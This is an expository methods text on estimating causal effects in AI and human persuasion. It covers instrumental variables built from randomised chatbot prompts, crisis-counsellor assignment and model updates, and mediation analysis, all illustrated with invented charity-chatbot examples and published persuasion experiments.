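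Suppose a charity randomly gives its chatbot one of two prompts. The story prompt tells it to describe the life of a particular child, and the plain prompt does not mention stories. Among 1,000 people who get the plain prompt, 200 (20%) hear a story and 500 (50%) donate. Among 1,000 who get the story prompt, 700 (70%) hear a story and 550 (55%) donate. The story prompt raises donations by 5 percentage points, but only half of the people hear a story because of it. If the story accounts for the whole gain, it must have raised donations by 10 points among that half.

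### Four conditions and a ratio

This calculation depends on four conditions. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* (Walker, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) defines an instrument by the first three. The fourth is one of several assumptions that let researchers estimate a single number instead of a range.

- **Relevance:** the prompt changes how often the chatbot tells a story.
- **Independence:** the prompt and the donation have no common cause.
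- **Exclusion:** the prompt affects donations only by changing whether people hear a story.
- **Monotonicity:** the story prompt never stops the chatbot from telling a story that it would have told with the plain prompt.

Randomising the prompt ensures independence, and the researcher can check relevance by counting stories. The data can sometimes contradict the other two conditions but can never prove them.

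In *Instrumental Variables*, Imbens (2014) sorts people by how they would respond to each value of the instrument. Here, always-takers would hear a story with either prompt, never-takers with neither, and compliers only with the story prompt. The monotonicity assumption rules out defiers, who would hear a story only with the plain prompt. Because a chatbot's wording is partly random, these are groups of conversations rather than fixed types of people.

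Let Z be 1 for the story prompt and 0 for the plain one, and let D be 1 if the conversation contains a story. Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's outcomes with and without a story. Chance decides the prompt, so both groups contain about the same share of each type. The prompt does not change whether always-takers and never-takers hear a story, so by exclusion it does not change their donations either. The whole difference in donations must therefore come from the compliers:

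$$\mathrm{E}[Y\mid Z=1]-\mathrm{E}[Y\mid Z=0]=\pi_c\,\mathrm{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid\text{complier}]$$

Here π_c is the share of compliers. They are also the only people for whom the prompt changes D, so π_c equals the difference in how often the two groups hear a story. Dividing by it gives the ratio estimator, also known as the Wald estimator:

$$\mathrm{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid\text{complier}]=\frac{\mathrm{E}[Y\mid Z=1]-\mathrm{E}[Y\mid Z=0]}{\mathrm{E}[D\mid Z=1]-\mathrm{E}[D\mid Z=0]}=\frac{0.55-0.50}{0.70-0.20}=0.10$$

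Dividing by a small number also magnifies random error. With 1,000 people per prompt, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point difference runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points, so the interval for the story's effect is about 1 to 19 points. If the prompt had raised the use of stories by only 10 points, that interval would be five times as wide.

Errors in coding the strategy also bias the ratio. If the coder misses a fifth of the stories in both groups, the measured use of stories is 16% in one group and 56% in the other, and the ratio becomes 12.5 points instead of 10. Random coding errors usually make a strategy look less effective in an ordinary comparison, but here they make it look more effective.

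### Whose effect the ratio gives

The ratio is an average effect for compliers only. According to *Bridging Methodologies* (2024), Imbens and the economist Joshua Angrist named it the local average treatment effect in 1994. In the charity example, never-takers might be people who leave or agree to donate before the chatbot tells its story. Always-takers might be people who ask what their money would do for a child.

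The researcher cannot pick out individual compliers but can work out how they behave as a group. Anyone who hears a story with the plain prompt is an always-taker, and anyone who does not hear one with the story prompt is a never-taker. Suppose 60% of the first group and 40% of the second donate. The rates for compliers follow by subtraction:

| Type | People per 1,000 | Donate without a story | Donate with a story |
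|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 200 | Unknown | 60% |
| Compliers | 500 | 52% | 62% |
| Never-takers | 300 | 40% | Unknown |

Comparing everyone who heard a story with everyone who did not would give donation rates of 61% and 45%, a gap of about 16 points. This gap is larger than the effect on compliers because people who never hear a story are less likely to donate anyway.

Each of the two unknown cells could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the average effect of a story on all 1,000 people could be anywhere from −15 to +35 points. A charity that wanted to tell everyone a story could not rely on the 10-point figure.

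*Think Globally, Act Globally* (2014), a comment by epidemiologists on Imbens's article, objects that an effect on an unknown subset of people is of doubtful use for policy. Imbens compares this to a medical trial that included only men, where he would report the result for men and acknowledge that it leaves out women. That seems reasonable as long as researchers also report the share of compliers and the plain difference between the randomised groups. A charity that is only choosing between these two prompts needs the 5-point difference between the groups, which does not depend on assuming exclusion or monotonicity.

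The method also works in the earlier example of the civil and uncivil chatbots, where incivility had no effect on trust. Comparing civil with uncivil conversations made incivility appear to lower trust by almost 18 points. Changing the assigned chatbot raised the share of uncivil conversations from 20% to 55% but left average trust at 55, so the ratio is 0/0.35 = 0, which matches the true effect.

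Fresh and Shin point out that such an estimate would apply to people like the troll, who get drawn into incivility, but not to people like the therapist, who calm the chatbot down. It would also not apply to trolls who insult even a civil chatbot. They are always-takers, because their conversations are uncivil whichever chatbot they get.

### When the prompt changes more than the strategy

Suppose the story prompt also makes conversations longer, and the extra length alone raises donations by 3 points. Only 2 of the 5 points then come from the stories, so their true effect on compliers is 2/0.5 = 4 points, not 10. The ratio equals the true effect plus a bias, which is the prompt's other effects divided by the share of compliers. The less a prompt changes the strategy, the larger this bias becomes. If only 10% of people were compliers, the same 3 points would add 30 points to the estimate.

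Holding length fixed would not solve this, because length is a post-treatment variable. The charity could instead test a third prompt that lengthens conversations by the same amount without adding stories. If that prompt raised donations by 3 points, the researcher could subtract those points from the story prompt's effect, assuming that extra length has the same effect with and without stories. But a prompt may change features other than length. Fresh and Shin note that an instruction to be more empathetic may also change how engaged people are, how much they trust the chatbot and how emotional the conversation becomes. Researchers would need a separate instrument for each feature.

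Exclusion can also fail among always-takers, the people who would hear a story even without the story prompt. With the prompt, they might hear three stories instead of one, or a more moving one. The coder would record "story" with or without the prompt, but the prompt could still have changed the donation.

Imbens describes a similar worry about a flu experiment that randomly sent doctors letters encouraging vaccination. The letters raised the share of patients vaccinated by 11.9 percentage points and lowered flu-related hospital stays by 1.5 points. The ratio of these two effects gives an estimate of 12.5 hospital stays prevented per 100 compliers, with a standard error of 9. But doctors who received the letter may also have advised patients to avoid infection, including patients who would have been vaccinated anyway.

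The data can sometimes show that a prompt affects donations through something other than stories. When the outcome is a yes or no, a prompt that works only through stories cannot change the donation rate by more than it changes the share of people who hear a story, because each extra donor must be someone who heard a story because of the prompt. If a prompt raised the use of stories by 4 percentage points and donations by 6, the estimated effect of a story (6 divided by 4) would be 150 percentage points, which is impossible. Either the prompt also affected donations in another way or the result was due to chance.

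Walker and colleagues suggest checking whether an instrument still predicts the outcome where it cannot change the treatment. The charity could run both prompts with a filter that replaces every story with a plain fact. If the story prompt still raised donations, it must affect them in some way other than by adding stories.

Another check is to compare the estimates from different instruments. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the instruction to avoid facts removed about 12 claims per conversation and made the AI 7.2 points less persuasive, which gives a gain of about 0.6 points per claim. The instruction to be concise removed about 4 claims but made the AI 2.7 points more persuasive than in the standard dialogue, which gives a loss of about 0.7 points per claim. Chance could explain much of this conflict, because the second estimate is very uncertain. The first few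 facts may also matter more than later ones. But both instructions changed more than the number of facts, so neither ratio is a good estimate of a fact's effect.

### When the prompt pushes people in opposite directions

Monotonicity may fail even when a prompt asks for more of a strategy, because the target also affects what happens. Fresh and Shin give the example of an adversarial chatbot that makes some people hostile but leads others to steer the conversation towards friendliness.

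Without monotonicity, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\pi_c\,\tau_c-\pi_d\,\tau_d}{\pi_c-\pi_d}$$

where π_c and π_d are the shares of compliers and defiers, and τ_c and τ_d are the average effects of the treatment on them. Suppose an adversarial prompt makes 40% of conversations uncivil that would have been civil, and makes 10% civil that would have been uncivil. Incivility lowers trust by 5 points in the first group and by 20 in the second. The ratio is (0.4 × −5 − 0.1 × −20)/0.3 = 0. The researcher would conclude that incivility is harmless even though it lowers trust in both groups.

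Imbens notes that a few defiers bias the estimate only slightly if there are many more compliers. Defiers cause no bias if the effect is the same for everyone. With an AI persuader, a researcher can also block the strategy completely in one group. If a filter stops the chatbot from telling any stories with the plain prompt, there can be no always-takers or defiers, and the ratio gives the effect on everyone who hears a story with the story prompt. However, the filter must not make the plain conversations worse in some other way.

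### Crisis counsellors as instruments

When the persuader is human, the person assigned to a conversation can serve as the instrument, as the prompt can when the persuader is an AI. Zhang and colleagues studied counsellors at Crisis Text Line, a free service in which volunteers exchange text messages with people in distress. They wanted to know whether the service could get better results by giving more conversations to counsellors with certain habits. They analysed the first 80 conversations of each of the 4,861 counsellors who had taken at least that many.

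The study used two outcomes. The first was whether the person seeking help, called the texter, rated the conversation as helpful. Only 29% of conversations received a rating, and 87% of those ratings were positive. The second was whether the conversation reached a proper close or the texter stopped responding. 72% of conversations reached a proper close.

Counsellors chose their own shifts, but Zhang and colleagues assumed that the service assigned conversations at random within each shift. In a footnote, they describe this assignment as an instrument for the kind of conversation a texter has. Assignment is not exactly random, because the service gives priority to people who are clearly suicidal, and experienced counsellors can take several conversations at once.

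The study separates two biases. The first is assignment bias, which arises from the differences between shifts mentioned earlier. Between midnight and 6 am, 75% of conversations closed properly, compared with 68% between noon and 6 pm. To remove this bias, Zhang and colleagues compared counsellors only within the same three-month period, day of the week and six-hour block.

The second bias comes from the interaction and would remain even with perfect random assignment. A counsellor who happens to get several cheerful texters will probably write more cheerfully and also receive better ratings. If the researcher measures tone and ratings in the same conversations, the cheerful style will appear to have improved the ratings. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured each counsellor's behaviour in even-numbered conversations and the outcomes in odd-numbered ones, because a counsellor's habits carry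 over from one set to the other but a particular texter's mood does not.

Before these corrections, counsellors with longer conversations seemed much better at bringing them to a proper close. Most of this correlation disappeared when length and closure were measured in separate conversations, and the rest was not significant within shifts. The original correlation was close to circular, because a conversation ends early when the texter abandons it. Closed conversations averaged 28.4 messages and abandoned ones 20.0. Positive tone was also a poor guide to which counsellors would get better outcomes.

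Writing longer messages and using words more similar to the texter's still predicted better ratings. The other correlations may have shrunk partly because of noise, since splitting the data leaves fewer conversations for each measurement. But noise should have affected the correlations with ratings most, because so few texters gave ratings, and these two still held.

Zhang and colleagues used habits from each counsellor's first 40 conversations to predict which of two counsellors would get better ratings in a later shift. The predictions were right 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 53.1% for predictions based on past ratings. Predictions of closure from habits were right only 50.8% of the time. In a simulation that gave all conversations to the quarter of counsellors with the best predicted ratings, ratings improved in 74% of the 55 shifts. No service has tested this,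 and counsellors might do worse with a heavier workload.

### The earlier counsellor correlations

In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) ranked 113 counsellors at a text-message crisis service by how often texters reported feeling better, then compared the top 40 with the bottom 40. To make the comparison fairer, they looked at how counsellors responded when texters described their problems in nearly identical ways.

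The more successful counsellors wrote longer responses (15.8 words and punctuation marks on average, compared with 11.8) and had longer conversations (57.0 messages, compared with 46.7). They were also three times as likely to check that they had understood, for example by starting with "that sounds like".

Althoff and colleagues checked whether the successful counsellors had chosen easier cases. Successful and less successful counsellors both took the request at the top of the queue about 60% of the time, worked similar shifts and dealt with similar problems. But people who texted successful counsellors wrote slightly longer descriptions of their problems, which the researchers took as a sign that assignment was not perfectly random.

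The ranking and the measurements of behaviour also came from the same conversations, so luck could affect both. If 113 equally good counsellors each had 25 conversations with a 62% chance of success, the top 40 would still appear to succeed about 72% of the time and the bottom 40 about 52%. Luck would matter less for counsellors with more conversations, but it would always affect the ranking to some extent.

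The two studies had consistent results for longer messages, which makes that finding more credible, but conflicting results for similarity. In the earlier study, successful counsellors used words less similar to the texter's. The results may differ because Althoff and colleagues measured the response to the texter's first description of the problem, while Zhang and colleagues averaged over whole conversations. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a texter can find a conversation helpful without feeling better.

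### A cause or the mark of a better counsellor

Even if texters do better with counsellors who write longer messages, the length itself may not help them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it could be a proxy for something harder to measure, such as eloquence. A service that sends more conversations to these counsellors would benefit either way. But if eloquence is the cause, telling other counsellors or a chatbot to write more would achieve little.

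The counsellor is a poor instrument for message length because the exclusion condition fails. A texter assigned to a different counsellor gets someone who differs in more than how much they write. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they use doctors' prescribing preferences as instruments. For example, Walker and colleagues point out that doctors who often prescribe one heart drug may also prescribe another that prevents heart disease.

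Monotonicity is also doubtful. It requires that a counsellor who writes more on average would write at least as much to every texter as a less wordy colleague would. Althoff and colleagues found that counsellors wrote more, relative to the texter, when the texter's description was short, and that this pattern was stronger among successful counsellors. A counsellor might therefore write more than a colleague to quiet texters but less to talkative ones.

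Economists face this problem when they use randomly assigned judges to study the effects of prison. Imbens gives a simpler case of two officials who decide whether to admit people to a programme. Monotonicity requires the more lenient official to admit everyone the stricter one would, which may not happen if they weigh the criteria differently. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) reviews ways to check such designs, and Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024) propose joint tests of random assignment, exclusion and monotonicity. Researchers could adapt these tests to counsellors, but a failed test might not show which condition was violated.

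### Model versions and updates

Versions of an AI model resemble different counsellors. Users often choose the version themselves, which breaks independence. An operator can restore independence by assigning versions at random, but a new version may also differ in length, accuracy, warmth and much else, so exclusion is hard to defend for any single strategy. Monotonicity may fail too, because a version that uses guilt more often overall might use it less with people who seem distressed.

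A model update is a weaker natural experiment when users can choose whether to switch. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) studied 246 people in the WildChat dataset who used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4 when it became available. The paper calls this a naturally occurring intervention "determined by users", and people who try a new model may be more curious or less satisfied than those who don't. The date when GPT-4 became available would be a better candidate for an instrument than each person's decision to switch, because users did not control it, although other things may have changed around the same time.

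When an update reaches everyone at once, researchers can only compare the periods before and after it. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compared reviews of successive versions of the Character AI app but did not follow individual users. Ratings might fall after an update because it made people unhappy, or because different people were writing reviews.

A staggered update, which reaches some users before others, gives researchers a comparison group. Suppose an update makes a charity's chatbot use guilt in 50% of conversations instead of 20%. In the first region updated, the donation rate rises from 40% to 50% as December begins. Over the same period, it rises from 42% to 49% in a region still using the old version. If donations would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both regions, the update added 3 percentage points. Dividing this by the 30-point rise in the use of guilt suggests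 that using guilt raises the donation rate by 10 points among people whose conversations the update changed.

The operator could make the assumption about equal trends more plausible by choosing at random who gets the update first. This would not make the exclusion assumption more plausible, because the new version might also write more fluently. If that alone adds 3 points, guilt has no effect. If the chatbot keeps notes between conversations, the new version might also use what the old version learned about a returning user, so the two versions would not be fully separate.

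Exclusion is easier to defend when the random choice is closer to the message. In the proposed trial of guilt against information after a first refusal, the software's random draw can serve as an instrument for the message each target receives. Suppose the model declines to write 10% of the guilt messages and sends information instead. If 30% of people assigned to information donate and 25.5% of those assigned to guilt do, assignment to guilt lowers donations by 4.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.9, the share of people whose message depended on the draw, gives a fall of 5 points among those people. The two groups are the same on average before the draw, and monotonicity holds if nobody assigned to information receives guilt. Exclusion would still fail if the model sent some people a softened appeal to guilt that the coder labelled as information.

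## Whether replies or content carry the effect: mediation analysis

A prompt works as an instrument only if it affects the outcome through a single strategy. Researchers often expect several routes and want to know how much of the effect goes through each. A chatbot's opening question might raise donations because of what it gets the target to say, or because of what the target reads. Mediation analysis is meant to divide an effect between such routes. The mediator can be a reply or a feature of the persuader's messages, such as the number of facts in them.

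### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose a charity's chatbot opens at random with either a fact about its work or a question about whether children's welfare matters to the target. Let A be 1 for the question and 0 for the fact, and let M be 1 if the target replies that it does matter. M(1) and M(0) are the replies a target would give after each opening, and Y(a, m) is the outcome after opening a and reply m. Then

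$$\text{total effect}=\mathrm{E}[Y(1,M(1))]-\mathrm{E}[Y(0,M(0))]$$

$$\text{natural direct effect}=\mathrm{E}[Y(1,M(0))]-\mathrm{E}[Y(0,M(0))]$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect}=\mathrm{E}[Y(1,M(1))]-\mathrm{E}[Y(1,M(0))]$$

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the opening switches from a fact to a question but each target's reply stays as it would have been if the opening had been the fact. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the opening remains the question and only the reply changes, from what it would have been after the fact to what it would be after the question. The two add up to the total effect. Judea Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined effects of this kind without holding the mediator, here the reply, constant at a value the researcher picks.

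Say that 70% of targets reply that it matters after the question and 20% do after the fact, that chance alone decides which targets these are, and that the donation rates are as follows:

| Opening | Says it matters | Does not say so |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 54% | 34% |
| Fact | 50% | 30% |

After the question, 48% donate (0.7 × 54% + 0.3 × 34%), compared with 34% after the fact, so the total effect is 14 points. If people were asked the question but replied as they would have to the fact, 38% would donate (0.2 × 54% + 0.8 × 34%). The direct effect is therefore 4 points (38 − 34) and the indirect effect is 10 points (48 − 38).

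Researchers can estimate the 38% only by making assumptions, because it comes from a situation that can never occur, in which people who get the question give the reply they would have given to the fact.

### Adding the reply to a regression

In 1986, the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny proposed a method that became standard in their field. The researcher fits three regressions:

$$Y=\alpha_1+\beta_1A+\varepsilon_1$$

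$$M=\alpha_2+\beta_2A+\varepsilon_2$$

$$Y=\alpha_3+\beta_3A+\gamma M+\varepsilon_3$$

If β₁, β₂ and γ all differ significantly from zero, the researcher takes β₂γ as the indirect effect and β₃ as the direct effect. In the example above, the question makes the reply 50 percentage points more common and the reply adds 20 points to the donation rate, so β₂γ is 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, the correct indirect effect.

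Studies of AI persuasion still use versions of this method. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) entered several persuasion strategies as parallel mediators between the experimental condition and whether people chose a sponsored product. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) planned to test whether trust and perceived objectivity mediated an effect of a model's perceived nationality, but dropped the test after finding no total effect.

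Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, point out that a total effect is not necessary, because a direct and an indirect effect can cancel out. They also worked out when β₂γ has a causal meaning. Their main assumption has two parts:

$$\{Y(a',m),\,M(a)\}\perp A\mid X$$

$$Y(a',m)\perp M(a)\mid A=a,\,X$$

X is everything the researcher measured before the conversation. The first part of the assumption is that the opening is as good as random, which a coin toss ensures. The second is that among people with the same opening and the same X, the reply is as good as random with respect to the outcome. Imai and colleagues call the combined assumption sequential ignorability. It is stronger than the assumption of the same name for messages, because X cannot include anything the treatment may have changed. The regressions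 also require linear effects and an indirect effect that is the same under both openings.

Randomising the opening with a coin toss can satisfy the first part but not the second, because the target still decides how to reply. In the earlier invented data, where no message affects donations, the guilt opening cuts the share of warm replies from 50% to 25%, so β₂ is −0.25. Warm repliers donate more often because more of them are receptive, and γ comes out at about 0.31. The researcher would conclude that the guilt opening lowers donations by 7.7 percentage points through colder replies and raises them by the same amount in some other way. Neither effect exists, even though the researcher randomised the opening perfectly.

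The same problem can arise when the mediator is a feature of the AI's own text, such as the number of facts, because what the AI writes also depends on the target.

### An earlier reply that affects a later one

Most conversations contain several replies. If the mediator is the second reply, the first one gets in the way:

opening → first reply → second reply → donation

opening → first reply → donation

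Again, the researcher can neither ignore the first reply nor simply hold it fixed. The g-formula solves this problem for sequences of messages but not for natural effects, even when the researcher has recorded the first reply and there are no hidden confounders.

Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for a target who receives the guilt opening and gives the first reply that guilt provokes, but then gives the second reply that would have followed a neutral fact. To estimate its average, the researcher must know how each person's first reply to guilt relates to the same person's first reply to the fact, but each person gives only one of these replies.

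In an invented case, half of people are annoyed in their first reply and half are calm, whichever opening they receive. Of the annoyed people, 80% refuse to donate in their second reply, compared with 20% of the calm ones. People who are calm in their first reply and do not refuse in their second donate 60% of the time, and everyone else donates 20% of the time. Overall, 36% donate after either opening.

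If both openings annoy the same people, the indirect effect through the second reply is zero. If each opening annoys exactly the people the other would have left calm, the indirect effect is +12 points and the direct effect is −12. Both cases would produce the same data, so collecting more conversations would not help the researcher tell them apart.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved that experiments cannot separate a treatment's direct effect from its effect through a mediator when the treatment changes a variable that affects the outcome both through the mediator and by another route. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival directly and also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics. No experiment can therefore determine how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as they would have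 without AZT.

The analysis can still work under a further assumption. Imai and colleagues describe one from Robins, that the direct effect on each person is the same whatever value the mediator takes. In a conversation, guilt would have to change a person's chance of donating by the same amount whether or not they later refused. That is hard to believe if people who refuse rarely go on to donate.

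Other researchers change the estimand to interventional effects, which replace each person's second reply with one drawn at random from the replies people give after a particular opening. Researchers can estimate these effects even when the opening changes the first reply, but *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues* (Yu, Ge and Elwert, 2024) shows that they can differ greatly from natural effects and even have the opposite sign. In the invented case, half of people refuse after either opening, so the interventional indirect effect is zero even when the natural one is 12 points.

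Yu and colleagues propose a test that compares the total effect with its interventional version. If the two differ, the direct effects, the indirect effects or both must differ too. Using data from a housing-voucher trial as an illustration, they estimated a total effect on mental health of 0.084 and an interventional version of 0.002. But matching totals don't show that the direct and indirect effects match. In the invented case, both totals are zero because the errors in the direct and indirect effects cancel out.

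### Holding the later reply fixed

The controlled direct effect is easier to estimate because it sets the mediator to the same value for everyone:

$$\mathrm{CDE}(m)=\mathrm{E}[Y(1,m)-Y(0,m)]$$

The controlled direct effect answers a narrower question, such as whether a guilt opening would still lower donations if nobody promised to donate. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, recommend estimating it to researchers who would otherwise control for a variable on the causal path and check whether the treatment effect disappears. According to *Some Doubly and Multiply Robust Estimators of Controlled Direct Effects* (2020), the assumptions allow for confounders that the treatment itself changed, provided the researcher recorded them. The first reply can therefore be one of these confounders.

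Sequential g-estimation is one way to calculate it. Suppose half of people reply warmly to a factual opening and a quarter reply warmly to a guilt-based one. In their second reply, 60% of the warm repliers promise to donate, as do 20% of the cold ones. Of the cold repliers who make no promise, 30% donate. A warm first reply raises the donation rate by 20 points and a promise raises it by 40, and no hidden trait affects the replies or the donations. Then 56% donate after the factual opening and 47% after the guilt-based one, so the total effect of guilt is −9 points.

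1. The researcher regresses donations on the opening and both replies, and finds that a promise adds 40 points.
2. The researcher subtracts those 40 points from the outcome of everyone who made a promise.
3. The researcher compares the adjusted averages for the two openings, leaving out both replies. These are 40 after the fact and 35 after guilt, so the controlled direct effect is −5 points.

A single regression gives the wrong estimate of the opening's effect whether or not it includes the first reply. With both replies included, the estimate is zero, because the opening acts only through the first reply. Without the first reply, the estimate is −4.2 points, because the regression attributes some of the effect of warmth to promises. The total effect and the controlled direct effect differ by 4 points, but this difference equals the indirect effect only under an assumption like Robins's.

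The usual version of the method also assumes that a promise has the same effect after a warm first reply as after a cold one. Zhou and Wodtke (2018) propose regression-with-residuals, which drops this assumption. When there are more replies, the researcher can remove their effects one at a time, starting with the last. *Comparison of g-estimation approaches for handling symptomatic medication at multiple timepoints* (2024) describes this procedure for an Alzheimer's study in which patients could take additional medication at several points.

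Hidden receptiveness is a bigger problem for conversations. If receptive people are more likely both to promise and to donate, the 40 points in the first step will be too high, and subtracting them will distort the result. A charity also cannot set a target's reply, so a controlled direct effect for replies describes an intervention nobody could carry out. This effect is more useful when the mediator is the chatbot's second message, because it then compares two policies the charity could run, such as "guilt, then a fact" and "a fact, then a fact".

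### How strong the hidden confounding would have to be

Because the data cannot show whether replies are as good as random, Imai and colleagues propose a sensitivity analysis based on the parameter ρ (rho). This is the correlation between ε₂ and ε₃, the parts of the mediator and the outcome that the regressions leave unexplained. If a hidden trait makes people both warmer and more generous, ρ is positive. For any given ρ, the indirect effect is

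$$\frac{\beta_2\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\left\{\tilde\rho-\rho\sqrt{\frac{1-\tilde\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}\right\}$$

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of ε₁ and ε₂, and ρ̃ is the correlation between the mediator and the outcome among people who received the same treatment. The indirect effect is zero when ρ equals ρ̃, so the researcher can calculate this tipping point from the data. In the invented guilt data the tipping point is 0.29, and receptiveness produces a correlation of exactly that size.

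Imai and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley on how news stories frame an issue. The experimenters randomly assigned 136 students to see a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a free speech issue or a threat to public order. The public order story made students rate public order as more important. Their tolerance of the Klan was also 0.54 points lower on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant. The estimated indirect effect on tolerance through concern for public order was −0.51 points (95% interval −0.97 to −0.05).

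This estimate stays negative unless ρ is below −0.68, but the result is less secure when we allow for chance, because the interval includes zero once ρ falls below −0.49. Political conservatism is an obvious hidden confounder, but it would probably raise both concern for order and tolerance of the Klan, making ρ positive and the true indirect effect even more negative. A strong dislike of the Klan could make ρ negative, because students who felt it would worry more about the rally and tolerate it less. To bring ρ down to −0.68, such a trait would have to explain about 68% of the remaining variation in both measures, which seems like a lot.

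The method covers only hidden traits that people had before the treatment, not confounders that the treatment changed, so it suits a first reply better than a later one. Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, add that a single number such as ρ hides differences in confounding between treatment groups, values of the mediator and types of people. They instead derive limits from both how strongly a hidden trait affects the outcome and how unevenly it is spread across values of the mediator.

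### When the control group has no conversation

In some experiments the mediator does not exist for half of the participants. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation through Text* (Tierney and Volfovsky, 2021) examines an experiment that invited some American Democrats and Republicans to chat anonymously about gun control or immigration with someone from the other party. The control group had no chat and therefore no partner. The conversations reduced political polarisation, and the researchers wanted to know whether polite partners were the reason.

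The researchers scored the politeness of all the messages each participant received. Among the 819 people who completed at least ten exchanges, those whose partners were one standard deviation more polite depolarised by a further 0.069 standard deviations. But the researchers could not estimate the effect of the chat on politeness (β₂ in the earlier regressions) because the control group had received no messages.

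Tierney and Volfovsky therefore filled in the missing scores. They used data from the treated group to predict from demographics how polite each control participant's partner would have been, then varied the assumed effect of the chat on politeness. The indirect effect became statistically significant once that assumed effect reached 0.09 standard deviations, at which point politeness would account for about 4% of the total effect. If the chat raised politeness by 0.23 standard deviations, the difference between the immigration and gun control conversations, politeness would account for about 10%.

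These percentages are valid only if the 0.069 is a causal effect. The experiment assigned partners at random, but a friendly participant would get more polite messages from any partner and might also have been more willing to think better of the other party. Tierney and Volfovsky acknowledge this and rely on demographic controls. The politeness score is also a sum over messages, so it may partly measure how long people were willing to talk.

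### Information density across randomised prompts

Experiments with many randomised conditions offer another kind of evidence. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They randomly assigned one of eight strategy prompts to each persuasive conversation. The prompt to provide facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Prompts for moral reframing and deep canvassing (a technique that relies on listening and shared experience) moved opinions less than the basic one.

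Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight prompts, the average number of claims correlated with persuasion at 0.77, although the 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. Across all the randomised conditions, the number of claims explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

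This is better evidence than a correlation among individual conversations, because the researchers assigned the prompts at random. Differences between prompts in average claims and average persuasion are therefore effects of the prompts.

Even so, the correlation does not isolate the effect of the claims, because each prompt also changes other things. Suppose four prompts produce 5, 10, 15 and 25 claims per conversation, and also make the AI sound more authoritative, with ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 5. If each point of authority adds 1.5 points of persuasion and claims add nothing, the prompts will have effects of 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 7.5 points. Claims will then correlate perfectly with persuasion, at 0.30 points per claim. The researcher is in effect using the prompts as instruments for claims, and the exclusion condition fails because the prompts also affect persuasion through authority.

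One result suggests that claims explain only part of the persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate messages would persuade most, and sent that one. With open-source models, this added 1.15 claims per conversation and raised persuasion by 2.32 points. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of those points.

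### Learning, attitudes and signing petitions

A mediator that matters for one outcome may not matter for another. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which AI models tried to get British adults to sign real petitions. The experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

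After the conversation, participants rated how much they had learned. The researchers compared the average rating in each condition with that condition's effects:

| Correlation of self-reported learning with | First experiment (15 conditions) | Second experiment (8 strategies) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support for the petition | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Effect on signing it | −0.15 | −0.16 |

The information prompt showed the same split in the second experiment. It was among the best at changing attitudes but raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. A prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that information drives attitudes but not behaviour. They suggest that changing minds differs from mobilising people who already agree, because attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support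 the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did.

The correlations with signing are imprecise because there are only eight strategies. A rough 95% interval around −0.16 runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so learning could still matter a good deal. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The information prompt's low rank is firmer evidence, because it comes from a randomised comparison. It shows that prompting the AI for more information is not the best way to get signatures. Information may still help, since all the strategies worked and the AI may have given some information under each.

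The strong correlations with attitudes have a different weakness, because participants reported their learning afterwards. People whose minds had changed may have assumed they had learned something. Conditions that persuaded more people would then get higher learning ratings, even if learning had not caused the persuasion. Randomising the conditions does not rule this out, since learning and attitudes both result from the conversation.

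### Changing the mediator directly

To test whether claims carry the effect of the information prompt, a researcher would have to randomise the number of claims separately from the prompt. For example, software could cap the AI at five claims in a random half of the conversations under each prompt, and use a model to replace any further claims with non-factual sentences of similar length and tone. Suppose the information prompt beats the basic one by 3 points without the cap and by 1 point with it. At five claims or fewer, the prompt would have a direct effect of 1 point, and the other 2 points would depend on the extra claims. However, the replacements might make the AI less coherent, so the researcher should also test a version that rewrites the same number of sentences without removing facts.

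*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) moved in this direction by constraining the AI. If the AI's advantage over humans comes from the number of claims it makes, constraining it should make it seem less informative but no less empathetic or enjoyable. The paper reports converging evidence for this account, but part of that evidence comes from regressing final attitudes on the number of claims, which depends on assumptions like Baron and Kenny's.

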